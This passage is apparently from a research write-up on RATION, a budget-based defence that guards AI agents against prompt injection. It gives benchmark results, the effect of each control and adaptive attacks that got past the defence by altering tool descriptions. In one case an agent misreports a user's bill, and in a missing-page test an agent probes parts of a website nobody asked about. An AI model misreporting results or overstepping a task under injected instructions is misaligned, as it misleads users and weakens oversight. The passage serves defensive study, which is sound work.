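Task completion under attack rose on all four, presumably because the attacks distracted the agent less often. None of the 13 other defences in the main comparison had both a lower attack success rate and a higher completion rate under attack. On DTap, a defence that fixes the agent's tools in advance let 11.2% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

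DTap is the most informative of the four tests because it covers 14 fields of work and its agent was GPT-5.4. The other three used the older GPT-4.1, because GPT-5.4 without any defence resisted every attack on AgentDyn and all but 0.2% on AgentDojo. The near-perfect results on those two benchmarks therefore show what RATION adds to a weak model. The tests took their past runs from the same benchmark and the same agent, so the history was more representative than a company's logs might be. Real logs could also contain unnoticed attacks, which would raise the limits.

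The researchers added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn and on the telecom part of DTap:

| Controls | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit constraints on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + explicit totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
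| + limits on calls and tokens | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from constraints on single actions, which an ordinary access policy could express if someone wrote one for each task. The two cumulative controls accounted for about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn and 7% in telecom, though these shares could change if the controls were added in a different order. Moving the numerical limits to the 80th percentile or to the highest past value changed attack success by less than half a percentage point.

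Cumulative limits may be more useful when there is no attacker. In a separate test, a web page the agent needed was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, mostly by probing parts of the website that the user hadn't asked about. Each attempt could look reasonable on its own. With RATION, the agent did nothing unsafe in any run. The test was small, though, and the researchers didn't check which of the four controls made the difference.

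### Attacks designed against RATION

The researchers then gave an automated attacker a description of RATION and up to 200 attempts per task, with feedback after each. In the telecom tests, attack success rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and to 15.7% with another. As the game predicts, results against attacks that ignore the defence overstate its protection.

All the successful attacks by these two methods altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. In one case, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80. Every tool call was within the limits, and RATION doesn't check the final answer. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attacker optimise again, both methods' success rates fell to 1.2%. The researchers tested the rival defences only against attacks designed for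 RATION, so the results don't show how those defences would fare against an attacker who had studied them.

### Counting calls instead of expected harm

RATION compares each count with its own limit instead of multiplying a probability by an impact weight, which avoids most of the difficulties described so far. A count of tool calls needs no calibration, base rate or scale for damage. An attacker can't lower it by making an action look innocent, and a user can understand why the system stepped in. Checking calls also requires no extra language model computation, although in telecom the whole system used about a third more tokens than an unprotected agent.

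A count, however, measures how unusual a run is, not how much harm it could do. Deleting a database and correcting a typing error in a calendar are both single calls that change data. An agent with a limit of ten such calls could delete the database with its first one, unless an explicit constraint or the list of tools prevented it. The 95th percentile also isn't an amount of loss, so an organisation can't compare it with the loss from a wrongful block. A payments agent and a scheduling agent get the same percentile, although the harm from their mistakes differs greatly.

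The explicit totals come closest to measuring harm, because they can add up dollars as well as calls. Du and colleagues suggest that users of the system add other quantities for their own field. One could be a running total of p × I for each task. This would treat the database and the calendar differently, but it would again require good probabilities and impact weights, and errors in them would add up along with the risk.

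### Do budgets punish long honest tasks?

Any running total grows with the length of the task, so a budget can stop an honest agent just because it has a lot to do. With a budget of 10 and a product of 0.9 per step, a harmless task of 100 steps would end at step 11. RATION reduces this problem by setting limits for each kind of task and by asking the agent to reconsider instead of stopping it. But with each limit at the 95th percentile, up to 5% of the honest past runs exceeded it, and up to 15% may have exceeded at least one of the three limits.

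The evidence on how much this hurts is mixed. On AgentDyn, adding the limits on calls and tokens cut completion without attacks from 70.0% to 63.3%, and completion under attack also fell. In telecom, both rates rose by two or three points. Tight limits may not explain the drop on AgentDyn, because completion without attacks was 66.7% with limits at the 80th percentile but 61.7% with looser limits at the highest past value. These differences are a few tasks out of about 60, so chance could explain much of the pattern. RATION completed more of the long tasks than DRIFT, a rival that checks each step against a changing policy.

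Unrepresentative history seems more dangerous. When the researchers built the limits and tool lists from artificial requests instead of real past runs, task completion on ASB without attacks fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A company introducing an agent for a new kind of work would face a similar problem, because it has no past runs to learn from.

A limit that loosens for a long honest task also loosens for a long attack. Giving each task a new budget has the same weakness on a larger scale, because harm can add up across 100 tasks that each stay just below their limits. System S avoids this by counting all of a user's queries against one budget, but a busy employee then runs out sooner than an idle one. An organisation could use limits that loosen for calls and tokens, where exceeding them does little damage in itself, and fixed totals across tasks for money sent or records deleted. An agent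 with 500 invoices to pay would then need someone to approve a higher total before it starts.
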